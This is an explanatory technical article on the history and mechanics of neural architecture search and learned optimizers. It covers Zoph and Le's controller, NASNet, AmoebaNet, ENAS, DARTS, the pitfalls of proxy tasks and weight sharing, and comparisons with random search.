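# Neural architecture search and learned optimizers: the first attempts at machine-designed AI

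## Architectures, optimizers and the search loop

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated search for a neural network design that scores well on a chosen task. A learned optimizer is a small neural network that trains other neural networks, replacing the usual formula written by a person. Both belong to automated machine learning (AutoML), which is software that makes design choices an engineer would otherwise make. Research on them grew quickly from 2016, much of it at Google. It produced the image-recognition networks NASNet and EfficientNet, the learned optimizer VeLO, and Lion, an optimizer found by searching over short pieces of code. These were the first large attempts to automate part of AI design. They matter again now that language models do AI research, because they are a precedent whose results are known.

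### How a network trains

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". The calculation contains adjustable numbers called weights, and training sets them by repeating a short cycle. In each cycle, the network processes a new batch of examples. A loss function compares the outputs with the right answers and returns a single number, the loss, which is lower when the outputs are better. Calculus then gives the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if each weight increased. Finally, an update moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

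The simplest update is gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇fₜ(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the weights at step t, fₜ is the loss on the batch at that step, ∇fₜ(θₜ) is the gradient, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight is 2.0, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 1.95. Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction λ at each step by replacing θₜ on the right-hand side with (1 − λ)θₜ. This discourages the network from fitting its training examples too closely.

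The architecture is the structure of the calculation, made up of the layers, their operations and the connections between them. The designer of an image network decides how many layers it has, whether a given layer slides a small filter across the image (a convolution) or merges neighbouring values (pooling), and which earlier layers feed into it. Le and Zoph (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, put the number of candidate designs at about ten billion for a typical ten-layer network.

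The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Gradient descent is one such rule. The usual standard of comparison is AdamW, a hand-designed rule that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, built from an optimizer of 2014 called Adam. For each weight, at each step t, it computes:

- gₜ = ∇fₜ(θₜ₋₁), the gradient on the current batch.
- mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ, a running average of recent gradients. The constant β₁, by default 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade from the average.
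- vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ², a running average of squared gradients, with β₂ by default 0.999.
- m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ), which correct the two averages for having started at zero. The raised t is a power.
- θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ(αm̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε) + λθₜ₋₁), the new weight.

In the last line, α is again the learning rate (0.001 by default) and λ is the weight decay. The constant ε, 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero, and the multiplier ηₜ lets the engineer raise or lower the step size during a run. The division by √v̂ₜ separates Adam from gradient descent. At the first step, m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its absolute value, so apart from weight decay, every weight moves by almost exactly ηₜα, whether its gradient is large or small.

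The "W" refers to where the decay term sits. Common implementations of Adam added it to the gradient, so the same division scaled it down for weights with large gradients, and those weights shrank less than intended. Loshchilov and Hutter moved it outside the division and measured a 15% relative improvement in test error on image-recognition tasks.

AdamW owes its position more to its results in practice than to mathematical proof. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, proved that on a class of very simple problems Adam settles on the right answer only if the data have a symmetric distribution, whereas plain gradient descent on batches does so either way. They also count Adam and an extended variant among the most widely used optimizers for large language models, including GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that two newer optimizers, SOAP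 and Muon, consistently outperformed AdamW on models with billions of weights and trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. People designed both by hand, so beating AdamW is not unique to machine-made optimizers.

### Propose, score, choose again

All the systems in this history run the same loop. Software proposes a design, trains a network with it, scores the result, and uses the score to choose what to propose next. In Le and Zoph's version, a "controller" network proposes a "child" architecture, and the cycle repeats thousands of times until the controller is more likely to propose the kinds of design that have scored well. For optimizers, the proposal is an update rule, and the score is the loss that a network reaches when trained with that rule. In a 2018 talk (*Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*), Jeff Dean, then head of the research group Google Brain,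 said that a researcher who runs 50 experiments has to stop and study them before planning more, while the loop feeds the results straight into the next round.

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divided the loop into a search space, a search strategy and a method of estimating performance, and most of the field adopted the scheme. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a later survey with the same main title, write the goal as an optimization inside an optimization. In slightly simplified notation:

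choose a in A to minimize V(ŵ(a), a), where ŵ(a) is the w that minimizes T(w, a)

A is the search space, and a is one architecture in it. T is the loss on the training data, and V is the loss on validation data, which is held back from training. w denotes the network's weights, and ŵ(a) denotes the weights that training finds for architecture a. The inner problem, finding ŵ(a), takes an entire training run, and the search must solve or approximate it for every architecture it evaluates.

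The search space is the set of designs a search can propose, and people fix it beforehand. White and colleagues give sizes from a few thousand architectures to more than 10²⁰. Good designs are easy to find in a small space full of hand-picked decisions, while a large space built from primitive parts leaves more room for novelty but takes much longer to search. Google's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) likens a restricted space to house-building rules that forbid putting the wall above the roof. The researchers fixed the network's large-scale structure and let the search arrange the details. Elsken and colleagues thought image-classification searches were unlikely to beat existing networks by much, because engineers had built the search spaces from what they already knew worked, and the results could not differ fundamentally from it.

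The search strategy determines which design to try next. In reinforcement learning, a controller network generates designs and receives their scores as rewards, which makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led to good designs. An evolutionary strategy keeps a population of designs, picks one as a parent, changes it slightly (by adding a layer, for instance), trains the offspring and adds it to the population. Random sampling picks designs without using earlier scores and keeps the best one at the end. It is very easy to program, so it is a useful baseline for judging whether a more complex strategy is worthwhile.

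### Scoring on small tasks

Scoring candidates takes nearly all the computing power in a search. Elsken and colleagues estimate that training every candidate from scratch takes thousands of GPU-days (a GPU is the kind of processor that trains most networks). Searches therefore score candidates on a proxy task, a smaller task that stands in for the full one. Researchers shorten the training, use part of the data, lower the resolution of the images or shrink the network. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) used a proxy to find NASNet. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, they judged that searching directly on a large dataset would take too much computation, so they searched for a good building block on a small dataset and then transferred it. The incentive to use a proxy is even stronger for optimizers, since a full-size training run can last for months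 and a search needs very many runs.

The proxy gap is the difference between a design's score on the proxy task and its score on the large task. The search only needs to rank designs, so the gap can cause errors only when it varies from one design to another. Suppose design A scores 95% on the proxy and 80% on the large task, while design B scores 94% and 82%. The gap is 15 points for A and 12 for B, and the search picks A even though B does better on the large task.

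*EcoNAS* (2020) compares the ranking of networks after 30 and 600 passes through the training data and finds no guarantee that the order stays the same. Elsken and colleagues cite evidence that rankings can change dramatically when the reduced test is too far from the full one. They favour starting with small tests and moving the survivors to progressively larger ones, which reduces the risk but saves less computation. Dean raised a related condition in his talk, that automatic exploration works where there is a good metric for what one really cares about. A proxy score is by construction a metric for something else.

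### Gains that happen once and gains that compound

A successful search does not necessarily make the next one faster. Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 trial trainings to find a better optimizer and can run ten a day, so the search takes 100 days. The new optimizer reaches the same loss in half the steps. If the laboratory uses it only to train its products, it halves their training costs once, but the next search still takes 100 days.

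Now suppose the trials in the next search also use the new optimizer and run twice as fast, so that search takes 50 days. If each search halves the trial time again, the third takes 25 days and the fourth 12.5. The four searches take 187.5 days instead of 400, and the total stays below 200 however many more follow. Gains compound when each one makes the next easier or faster to find.

The arithmetic generously assumes that every search finds an equally large improvement in 1,000 trials. If each new halving takes twice as many trials as the last, the extra trials cancel out the speedup, and every search takes 100 days again. Many gains also do nothing to speed up the next search, such as an architecture that labels photographs more accurately but trains no faster.

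### Earlier attempts

Researchers were running versions of the loop long before they had enough computing power to make full use of it. Elsken and colleagues trace neuroevolution, the use of evolutionary algorithms to design neural networks, to work by Miller and colleagues in 1989, in which a genetic algorithm proposed architectures and gradient-based training set their weights. Many later systems evolved the weights as well. Once networks had millions of weights, gradient-based training set them better than evolution did on ordinary supervised tasks, and newer evolutionary searches went back to evolving only the architecture. Strategies other than evolution also succeeded, and by 2016 they had produced automatically tuned networks that beat human experts on competition datasets.

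Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, had a more ambitious goal, which was to build systems that improve their own methods of learning. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he dates his first concrete algorithms for self-improvement to his 1987 diploma thesis, in which programs evolved better methods of evolving programs, with further levels stacked on top. In 1994 he proposed learning systems that can modify the way they modify themselves, within a framework meant to keep only the changes that raised their rate of reward. His Gödel Machine of 2003 is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will be beneficial. Schmidhuber does not count tuning settings as true self-improvement, and by that standard the architecture searches of the 2010s fall short, because people wrote the controller's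 learning rule and the search never changed it.

He is an interested party claiming priority, and he stresses that computing in 1987 cost about 100 million times what it costs today. The practical results of that era were modest. MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017) reported that earlier experiments with software that learns to learn had not rivalled what people could design.

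### What Google expected in 2017

By then Google Brain's searches had matched or beaten human designs on some standard tests, and Google began to describe its hopes for the work, which were mostly about letting more people use machine learning. Experts were scarce and expensive, and in January 2017, as MIT Technology Review reported, Dean asked a conference: "Can we eliminate the need for a lot of machine-learning expertise?" In Google's *Making AI work for everyone*, which accompanied the company's developer conference that May, chief executive Sundar Pichai hoped that within three to five years AutoML would let hundreds of thousands of developers design neural networks for their own needs, something he said "a few PhDs" could do at the time. In a talk the following year, Dean estimated that perhaps 10,000 organizations were using machine learning in real products, while 10 million had data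 suited to it.

Google also hoped for faster research, though it was vaguer about this. "It could accelerate the whole field", Pichai wrote in an e-mail quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*. Quoc Le thought the method might help software learn without explicit human direction. He and Barret Zoph laughed when the magazine asked whether they were putting themselves out of a job. In a review of its Brain team's work in 2017, Google (2018) described automated machine learning as a capability that truly intelligent systems would need. These are large claims, but nobody at Google said in these statements that progress would compound, with AutoML making the next version of AutoML easier to find.

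The doubts at the time were mostly about computing power. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who had explored learning to learn in the 1990s, found the results exciting but said the method needed so much computing power that replacing experts, even partially, was not yet practical. Google's image-recognition search had used 800 GPUs. The Google team itself also raised the question of scale. In November 2017, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledged in *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* that their successes so far had been confined to small academic datasets, and asked how the method would perform on the large datasets for which people had invented their best designs.

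## The first architecture searches and NASNet

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le ran the architecture search at Google that needed 800 GPUs. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they used one network to write descriptions of other networks, and trained it to write better ones. Others had automated architecture design before, but White and colleagues credit this result, and the press attention it got, with starting the modern wave of research.

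### An architecture as a string

A list of numbers can specify a simple image network. Each convolutional layer takes five: the height and width of its filters, the stride in each direction (how many pixels the filter moves at each step), and the number of filters. In slides for a talk on the method, Le gives the example 3; 7; 1; 2; 36, which describes a layer of 36 filters, each 3 pixels high and 7 wide, that move 1 pixel at a time vertically and 2 horizontally. The next five numbers describe the next layer. The search allowed four filter heights, four widths, three strides in each direction and four filter counts, which makes 576 possible versions of one layer.

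The controller that writes the string is a recurrent network, which works through a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. At each step it outputs a probability for each allowed value. The program draws a value from those probabilities and feeds it back in as the next input, so the width of a filter can depend on the height just drawn. The controller also outputs the probability that each earlier layer feeds directly into the current one. These random draws sometimes produce a network that cannot run, so Zoph and Le added repair rules. For example, a layer with no input receives the image itself. The controller had only two layers of 35 units. The networks it described began with six layers and grew by two after every 1,600 samples.

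### From accuracy to a better controller

Once the string is complete, the program builds the network and trains it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Training took 50 passes through 45,000 of the images, with another 5,000 held back for validation. The reward was the cube of the highest validation accuracy in the last five passes. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so 90% and 93% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.80.

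Ordinary gradient descent cannot train the controller, because a filter height jumps from 3 to 5 with nothing in between, and so the accuracy has no gradient with respect to it. Zoph and Le instead used REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It estimates how to change the controller's weights φ so as to raise the expected reward J:

∇J(φ) ≈ (1/n) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; φ) · (Rₖ − b)

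n is the number of architectures in the batch, k indexes them, and t indexes the choices in each string. aₜ is the value drawn at step t, and P is the probability the controller assigned it, given the earlier draws. Rₖ is the reward of architecture k. The baseline b is a running average of earlier rewards.

The gradient of log P points towards controller weights that make the same choice more likely. The factor (Rₖ − b) sets the size and sign of the update, so all of a network's choices become more likely if its accuracy beats the recent average and less likely if it falls short. Good and bad choices within one string get the same credit because only the finished network has an accuracy, so it takes many samples to tell them apart.

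To see what the baseline does, suppose each of the four filter heights has a probability of 25%, the controller draws a height of 3, and the network earns a reward of 0.80 against a baseline of 0.75. If the update acts directly on the four scores behind the probabilities, with a step size of 1, the probability of height 3 rises to 25.9%. With a reward of 0.70, it would fall to 24.1%. Without the baseline, it would rise in both cases, to 42.6% and 40.2%, and the controller would strongly favour whatever it happened to draw first. The estimate is correct on average with or without the baseline b, as long as b does not depend on the current choice, but the baseline makes it much less noisy.

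The search used 800 GPUs because 100 copies of the controller ran in parallel, each training eight networks at a time. Zoph and Le trained the controller with Adam and picked the best network after the search had trained 12,800 architectures.

### Results on images and text

The best network the search produced had 39 layers and a test error of 4.47% on CIFAR-10. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which increased the number of weights from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and reduced the error to 3.65%. That was 0.09 percentage points better than a comparable DenseNet, a hand-designed network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, and 1.05 times as fast. The result differs between versions of the paper. The abstract on Google's research site gives an error of 3.84%, about 0.1 points worse than the best human-designed network.

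A newer DenseNet already had an error rate of 3.46% with 25.6 million weights. Zoph and Le considered the comparison with their own network inexact, because the DenseNet used 1×1 convolutions to reduce its number of weights and theirs did not.

Besides adding the filters, Zoph and Le placed pooling at layers 13 and 24 of the 39-layer network, had the controller make 13 layer decisions that each covered a block of three layers, and tuned the winner's learning rate and weight decay afterwards. A simpler search, without pooling or strides, gives some idea of what the controller contributed. It found a 15-layer network with an error of 5.50%. The error was 5.56% when Zoph and Le connected every layer to every later one, and 7.97% when they removed all the connections that skip layers. Skip connections, already standard in hand-designed networks, therefore lowered the error by about 2.5 points,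 while the controller's choice of which layers to connect lowered it by 0.06.

The second experiment used Penn Treebank, a small text dataset for testing how well a model predicts the next word. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the formula that a recurrent network applies at each word to update its memory. The usual choice was the LSTM, which people had designed in 1997. The controller filled in a tree of operations with eight leaves, deciding at each node whether to add or multiply two values and which of four functions to apply to the result. The tree allows about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, and the search could try at most 15,000 of them. According to Adrian Colyer's 2017 summary of the paper, the search trained 400 networks at a time on 400 ordinary processors (CPUs).

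The best model reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous record, but it had 54 million weights against 24 million. A version with 25 million weights scored 64.0, so at nearly equal size the gain was 2.0 rather than 3.6. That was still a clear improvement on a benchmark where the LSTM was hard to beat. Zoph and Le also replaced the LSTM in Google's translation system with the new cell, without further tuning, and gained 0.5 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. They described this improvement as "not huge". The cell went into TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, under the name NASCell.

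### NASNet: designing a cell

To design NASNet, Zoph and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as a proxy task for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The controller designed only a small module, called the cell, and the researchers built networks of any size by stacking copies of it. The best human-designed networks also repeated a few motifs many times.

NASNet has two kinds of cell. A normal cell keeps the height and width of what it receives, and a reduction cell halves both. All normal cells in a network have the same structure, but each copy learns its own weights, and the same goes for reduction cells. A cell takes as input the outputs of the two cells before it and consists of five blocks. For each block the controller makes five choices:

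1. a first input, from the cell's two inputs and the results of earlier blocks;
2. a second input, from the same options;
3. an operation to apply to the first input;
4. an operation to apply to the second input;
5. a way to combine the two results, by adding them or by stacking them side by side.

For a cell's first block, the controller might draw two inputs, A (the output of the previous cell) and B (the output of the one before it), along with 3×3 average pooling for A, a 3×3 depthwise-separable convolution for B, and addition to combine the results. Average pooling replaces each value in A with the mean of the 3×3 patch around it. The depthwise-separable convolution saves computation by filtering each channel of B separately and then mixing the channels. The block adds the two results position by position to make a new layer, C, so 0.5 from pooling and 0.2 from the convolution give 0.7.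 The second block can then take its inputs from A, B or C, and the third has four layers to choose from. After the fifth block, the cell stacks the results that no block has used and passes them on.

Elsken and colleagues note that Zoph and colleagues dropped the fifth choice in their experiments and always added the results. That leaves four choices for each of five blocks in two cells, or 40 decisions. White and colleagues put the number of possible architectures at 10³⁵.

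Everything else was fixed by hand:

- The skeleton. For CIFAR-10 it has three stacks of normal cells, separated by reduction cells. ImageNet networks have more reduction cells because the images are larger.
- The 13 operations, which the team collected from networks that people had already published. They were the identity (which passes values through unchanged); 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions; 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 depthwise-separable convolutions; a 3×3 dilated convolution, whose filter has gaps so that it covers a wider area; a 1×3 convolution followed by a 3×1, and a 1×7 followed by a 7×1; 3×3 average pooling; and 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch.
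- The size of the network, meaning the number of repeats in each stack and the number of filters at the start. The number of filters doubles whenever the image shrinks.
- The five blocks per cell. The team had not explored other numbers exhaustively, for lack of computing power.

Many later searches kept this general plan. White and colleagues complain that the effects of several of these decisions, such as using two kinds of cell, are still unclear.

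The NASNet search differed from the first mainly in using less computation per trial. Zoph and colleagues scored each cell in a small network with two repeats per stack, trained for 20 passes over the data instead of 50. They replaced REINFORCE with proximal policy optimization, a newer rule, because it was faster and more stable. After 20,000 architectures, they trained the best 250 to completion on CIFAR-10 and chose the winner from those. This second round guards against the proxy gap from short training but not the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which they could check only by building the large network.

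### How much better than human designs?

The cell transferred well. The largest NASNet's top-ranked label was correct for 82.7% of ImageNet test images (top-1 accuracy), 1.2 points above the best published human design. Zoph and colleagues reported that it used 28% less computation than that design, but the operation counts in their results, 23.8 billion per image against 32.0 billion, give a reduction of 26%.

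SENet, a hand-designed network whose results had not yet been formally published, matched NASNet's score of 82.7%. NASNet used 44% less computation than SENet, so the search produced a more efficient network but not a more accurate one. The advantage was clearer for small networks meant for phones, where NASNet scored 74.0% and the best hand-designed network that used similar computation scored 70.9%. NASNet also improved object detection, which means locating things in a picture, by 4 points over the previous best published result.

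Whether NASNet beat the best human design on CIFAR-10 depends on the training method. With cutout, which blanks out random patches of the training images, the large NASNet had an error of 2.40%, and Shake-Shake, the best hand-designed network, had 2.56%. Without cutout, NASNet had 2.97% and Shake-Shake 2.86%. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) finds the gap between human and machine designs smaller than researchers often claimed, particularly on CIFAR-10. Papers frequently left out the best human designs or did not train them under equal conditions. People also invented a regularization method for NASNet that improved its results by randomly dropping paths through the cell more and more often as training went on.

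### Evolution instead of a controller

The controller turned out to be replaceable. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept the NASNet plan of two cells in a fixed skeleton and searched it with an evolutionary algorithm. The resulting network, AmoebaNet, came from a loop with no learned parts:

1. Train 100 random architectures. These form the population.
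2. Draw 25 of them at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent with one random change, either connecting one input to a different layer or swapping one operation for another. (In 5% of cases the copy is exact.)
4. Train the child from scratch, add it to the population, and remove the oldest member.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until 20,000 networks have been trained. The output is the most accurate network from the whole run, even if it was removed along the way.

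Regularized evolution is unusual in removing the oldest member of the population, while the standard method removes the worst of the sample. Training is noisy, and the same architecture can score 91% in one run and 93% in another. Under the standard method, a network with one lucky score can stay in the population for the entire search and fill it with its offspring. Under regularized evolution, every network disappears after 100 rounds, however good it is. Its architecture survives only if descendants inherit it, train from scratch and score well again. Real and colleagues conjectured that this is why removing the oldest helps. They tested the idea on an artificial problem where noise was the only difficulty, and removing the oldest worked better.

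They also compared the search methods under equal conditions, which was rare at the time. Evolution, the reinforcement-learning controller and random sampling each had five full runs, with the same search space, training code and number of networks. Evolution reached half of its eventual accuracy in about half the time that the controller took. Their final accuracy was about equal, but the evolved networks needed less computation to run. Both methods did slightly better than random sampling.

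AmoebaNet-A, the best of the evolved networks, performed about as well as NASNet at the same size. It reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and its error on CIFAR-10 was 3.34%, compared with NASNet's 3.41%. Real and colleagues then enlarged it from 87 million weights to 469 million, the most their memory allowed, and it reached 83.9% on ImageNet, a new record. That gain of 1.1 points came from using four and a half times as much computation per image, not from the search.

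*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) reports an earlier evolutionary search at Google that designed whole networks rather than cells and reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, an error of 5.4%. Changing the search space, along with the removal rule and the training methods, cut evolution's error to 3.34%. Replacing the controller with evolution in the same space made almost no difference to final accuracy. Much of the progress between 2016 and 2018 therefore probably came from the search space, which people had designed.

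Evolution was simpler to run than reinforcement learning and stayed in use longer. White and colleagues report that reinforcement learning lost prominence after evolution and other methods beat it in direct comparisons. The work that produced Lion later used regularized evolution to search for optimizer code. AmoebaNet-D, a variant of AmoebaNet, won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training a network on ImageNet. Real and colleagues had made it by extending the direction of the evolutionary changes by hand and then optimizing the result for training speed.

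### What the searches cost

Zoph and Le reported using 800 GPUs for the first search but didn't say how long it ran, and later accounts disagree. White and colleagues give two weeks, and Elsken and colleagues give three to four weeks. The best source is the NASNet paper, which Zoph and Le co-wrote and which gives 28 days. That makes the total 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU. At two weeks, it would be 11,200 GPU-days.

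The 28-day figure is still a little puzzling. Each GPU had only 16 of the 12,800 networks to train, which allows 42 hours per network. This seems long for 50 passes through a small dataset, so the 28 days may cover more than one of the searches Zoph and Le described.

The NASNet paper also gives compute in the wrong unit. In a footnote, Zoph and colleagues report that the first search used 22,400 "GPU-hours" and their own used 2,000, but both numbers are GPU-days. The correct figures in GPU-hours are 24 times higher, at 537,600 and 48,000. The comparison table in *NSGA-Net* (2018) repeats the error.

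The figures for NASNet's hardware also differ, but by less. The NASNet paper's main text gives 500 GPUs for four days, but its appendix gives 450 GPUs. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameters Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) puts the search at 450 GPUs for three to four days, or 1,350 to 1,800 GPU-days, and *SNAS* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) lists it at 1,800 GPU-days.

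| Search | GPUs | Duration | GPU-days | Networks trained | GPU-days per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 | 28 days | 22,400 | 12,800 | 1.75 |
| NASNet | 500 | 4 days | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.10 |
| AmoebaNet | 450 | about 7 days | 3,150 | 20,000 | 0.16 |

NASNet's search used a small fraction of the GPU time of the first search, even though it trained more networks. The saving came entirely from faster trials, not from a controller that needed fewer attempts to find a good design. The trials were faster partly because NASNet ran on Nvidia P100 chips, which are faster than the K40s used in the first search. Zoph and colleagues estimated that their procedure was about seven times more efficient.

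These totals also cover just one run of each search. The comparison of evolution, the controller and random sampling took 15 runs of about 3,150 GPU-days each, roughly 47,000 in all, or twice the compute of the first search. Very few groups outside Google could have repeated it. By contrast, *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that a search on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, cost $37 in total, including the fees for the language model that ran it.

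## Cheaper search by sharing weights, and the comparison with random search

The early searches at Google trained each candidate network from scratch, recorded its accuracy and threw its weights away. In 2018, two methods, ENAS and DARTS, kept the weights and let all the candidates use them. This weight sharing cut the compute needed for a search from NASNet's 2,000 GPU-days to between half a GPU-day and four. Smaller groups could then run searches and check them, and in 2019 several reported that the leading methods did little better than picking designs at random.

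### ENAS: one network for every candidate

In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) built one large network that contains every architecture in the search space. Each position holds all the operations the search may choose, each with its own weights. The program forms a candidate architecture by selecting a few operations and connections. Two candidates that both apply a 5×5 convolution at the same position use the same filters, so training one also trains part of the other.

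The search alternates between two phases:

1. The program goes once through the training images. For each batch, the controller draws an architecture, and gradient descent updates only the weights which that architecture uses.
2. The program freezes the weights and trains the controller, typically for 2,000 steps. The reward is the accuracy of a drawn architecture on one batch of validation images, and the update rule is REINFORCE, as in Zoph and Le's search.

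At the end of the search, the controller draws several architectures, and the program retrains the best one from scratch. The search for a cell took 11.5 hours on one GPU. With cutout, the resulting network had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for a small NASNet. Pham and colleagues attributed the difference to the last step of the NASNet search, which trained many of the best candidates in full before choosing one.

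### DARTS: search by gradient descent

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did away with the controller by making the choice between operations gradual. DARTS (differentiable architecture search) runs all the candidate operations on every connection in the cell and blends their outputs:

ō(x) = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₖ exp(αₖ)

Here x is the input to the connection, and o and k run over eight candidate operations, one of which, "zero", stands for no connection. Each operation has an adjustable score αₒ. The second formula, a softmax, turns the scores into positive shares pₒ that add up to 1. If three operations score 1, 0 and 0, their shares are 58%, 21% and 21%. If their outputs are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, the connection outputs 0.61. A small change in a score makes a small change in the output, so gradient descent can tune the scores just as it tunes weights.

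The scores for all the connections together make up α, which describes the architecture. The goal is the two-level optimization that White and colleagues wrote down, with α in place of a discrete architecture: choose α to minimize the validation loss V(ŵ(α), α), where ŵ(α) is the set of weights w that minimizes the training loss T(w, α). Finding ŵ(α) exactly after every adjustment of α would take far too long, so DARTS settles for one step of gradient descent from the current weights:

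ŵ(α) ≈ w − ξ∇T(w, α)

The gradient here is with respect to w, and ξ is a learning rate. The program then alternates between changing α slightly to lower the validation loss at these approximate weights and changing w slightly to lower the training loss. Setting ξ to zero skips the look-ahead step and reduces the computation needed for the search, but the error of the final network rises from 2.76% to 3.00%.

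Keeping the two datasets apart matters even more. When Liu and colleagues tuned α and w in turn on the same pooled data, the error rose to 4.16%, worse than their random baseline. They suspected that α had overfitted the training images.

When the search ends, DARTS keeps the two strongest connections into each node of the cell, with the strongest operation on each. It discards everything else, including the weights, and trains a larger network made of copies of the cell. Liu and colleagues ran four searches of one GPU-day each and kept the best cell. The network built from it had an average error of 2.76% over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

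### How shared weights mislead a search

*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) points out that DARTS also shares weights, because its blended network holds the weights of every candidate. Both methods therefore evaluate each candidate using weights that are a compromise among many designs, and these weights can suit some designs better than others.

Suppose two candidates, A and B, share a single weight w. A has a loss of w² + 0.10, and B has a loss of 4(w − 1)² + 0.20. Trained separately, A reaches 0.10 at w = 0 and B reaches 0.20 at w = 1, so A is the better design. Shared training minimizes the average of the two losses, which gives w = 0.8. There A has a loss of 0.74 and B has a loss of 0.36, so the search picks B. This happens because B's loss rises more steeply away from its best weight, which pulls the shared weight closer to B's optimum than to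 A's.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, measured how often this happens. They took a search space of only 32 recurrent cells, trained each cell separately ten times, and compared the true ranking with the one from shared weights. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Over ten runs, tau averaged about zero. In a typical run, the shared weights ranked the sixth-best cell first. For image cells, tau was 0.195, which means that shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

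*Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports a weak correlation between designs' rankings under shared weights and their true rankings, and the correlation varied widely between runs. The design ranked first under shared weights was actually only the 15th to 19th best.

DARTS is also biased towards skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged. The usual explanation is that a skip connection has no weights to train, so it is useful from the first step, while the convolutions beside it still produce noise, and its score rises early. Because the shares add up to 1, the convolutions' shares then fall, their gradients shrink, and they train even more slowly. Skip connections also help the blended network to train, but only alongside the convolutions. DARTS deletes those convolutions when it reduces each connection to one operation, so the finished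 cell may have hardly any weights.

At worst, the accuracy of DARTS collapses. In a comparison in *LM-Searcher* (2025), it scores 54.30% on CIFAR-10, while two later methods reach 94.37%. *Λ-DARTS* (2022) is one of the variants designed to prevent this. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) describes a blunter remedy in a variant called P-DARTS, which randomly disables skip connections during the search and allows at most two in the finished cell. Humans chose that limit, although the search was supposed to make design decisions of this kind.

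### Giving random search a fair budget

Zoph and colleagues had already found that random search in the NASNet search space was only slightly worse than reinforcement learning on CIFAR-10, and they called it a "difficult baseline to beat". The papers on weight sharing nevertheless used easy baselines. Pham and colleagues trained one random pair of cells, which had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for ENAS under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues trained 24 random designs briefly and took the best, which had an error of 3.29%.

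Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested two versions of random search in the same search space as DARTS, with about as much computing power. The first used early stopping. It trained random designs for one pass through the data, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this up to 300 passes, which let it try more than 700 designs. The second used shared weights, as ENAS does, but with no controller. It trained a randomly drawn architecture on each batch, then scored 5,000 random architectures with the shared weights and kept the best.

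| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 (%) | Weights (millions) | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, best of 24 (published with DARTS) | 3.29 ± 0.15 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 ± 0.13 | 2.2 | 9 |
| ENAS (published) | 2.89 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85 ± 0.08 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| DARTS (rerun by Li and Talwalkar) | 2.78 ± 0.12 | 3.3 | 10 |
| DARTS (published) | 2.76 ± 0.09 | 3.3 | 5 |

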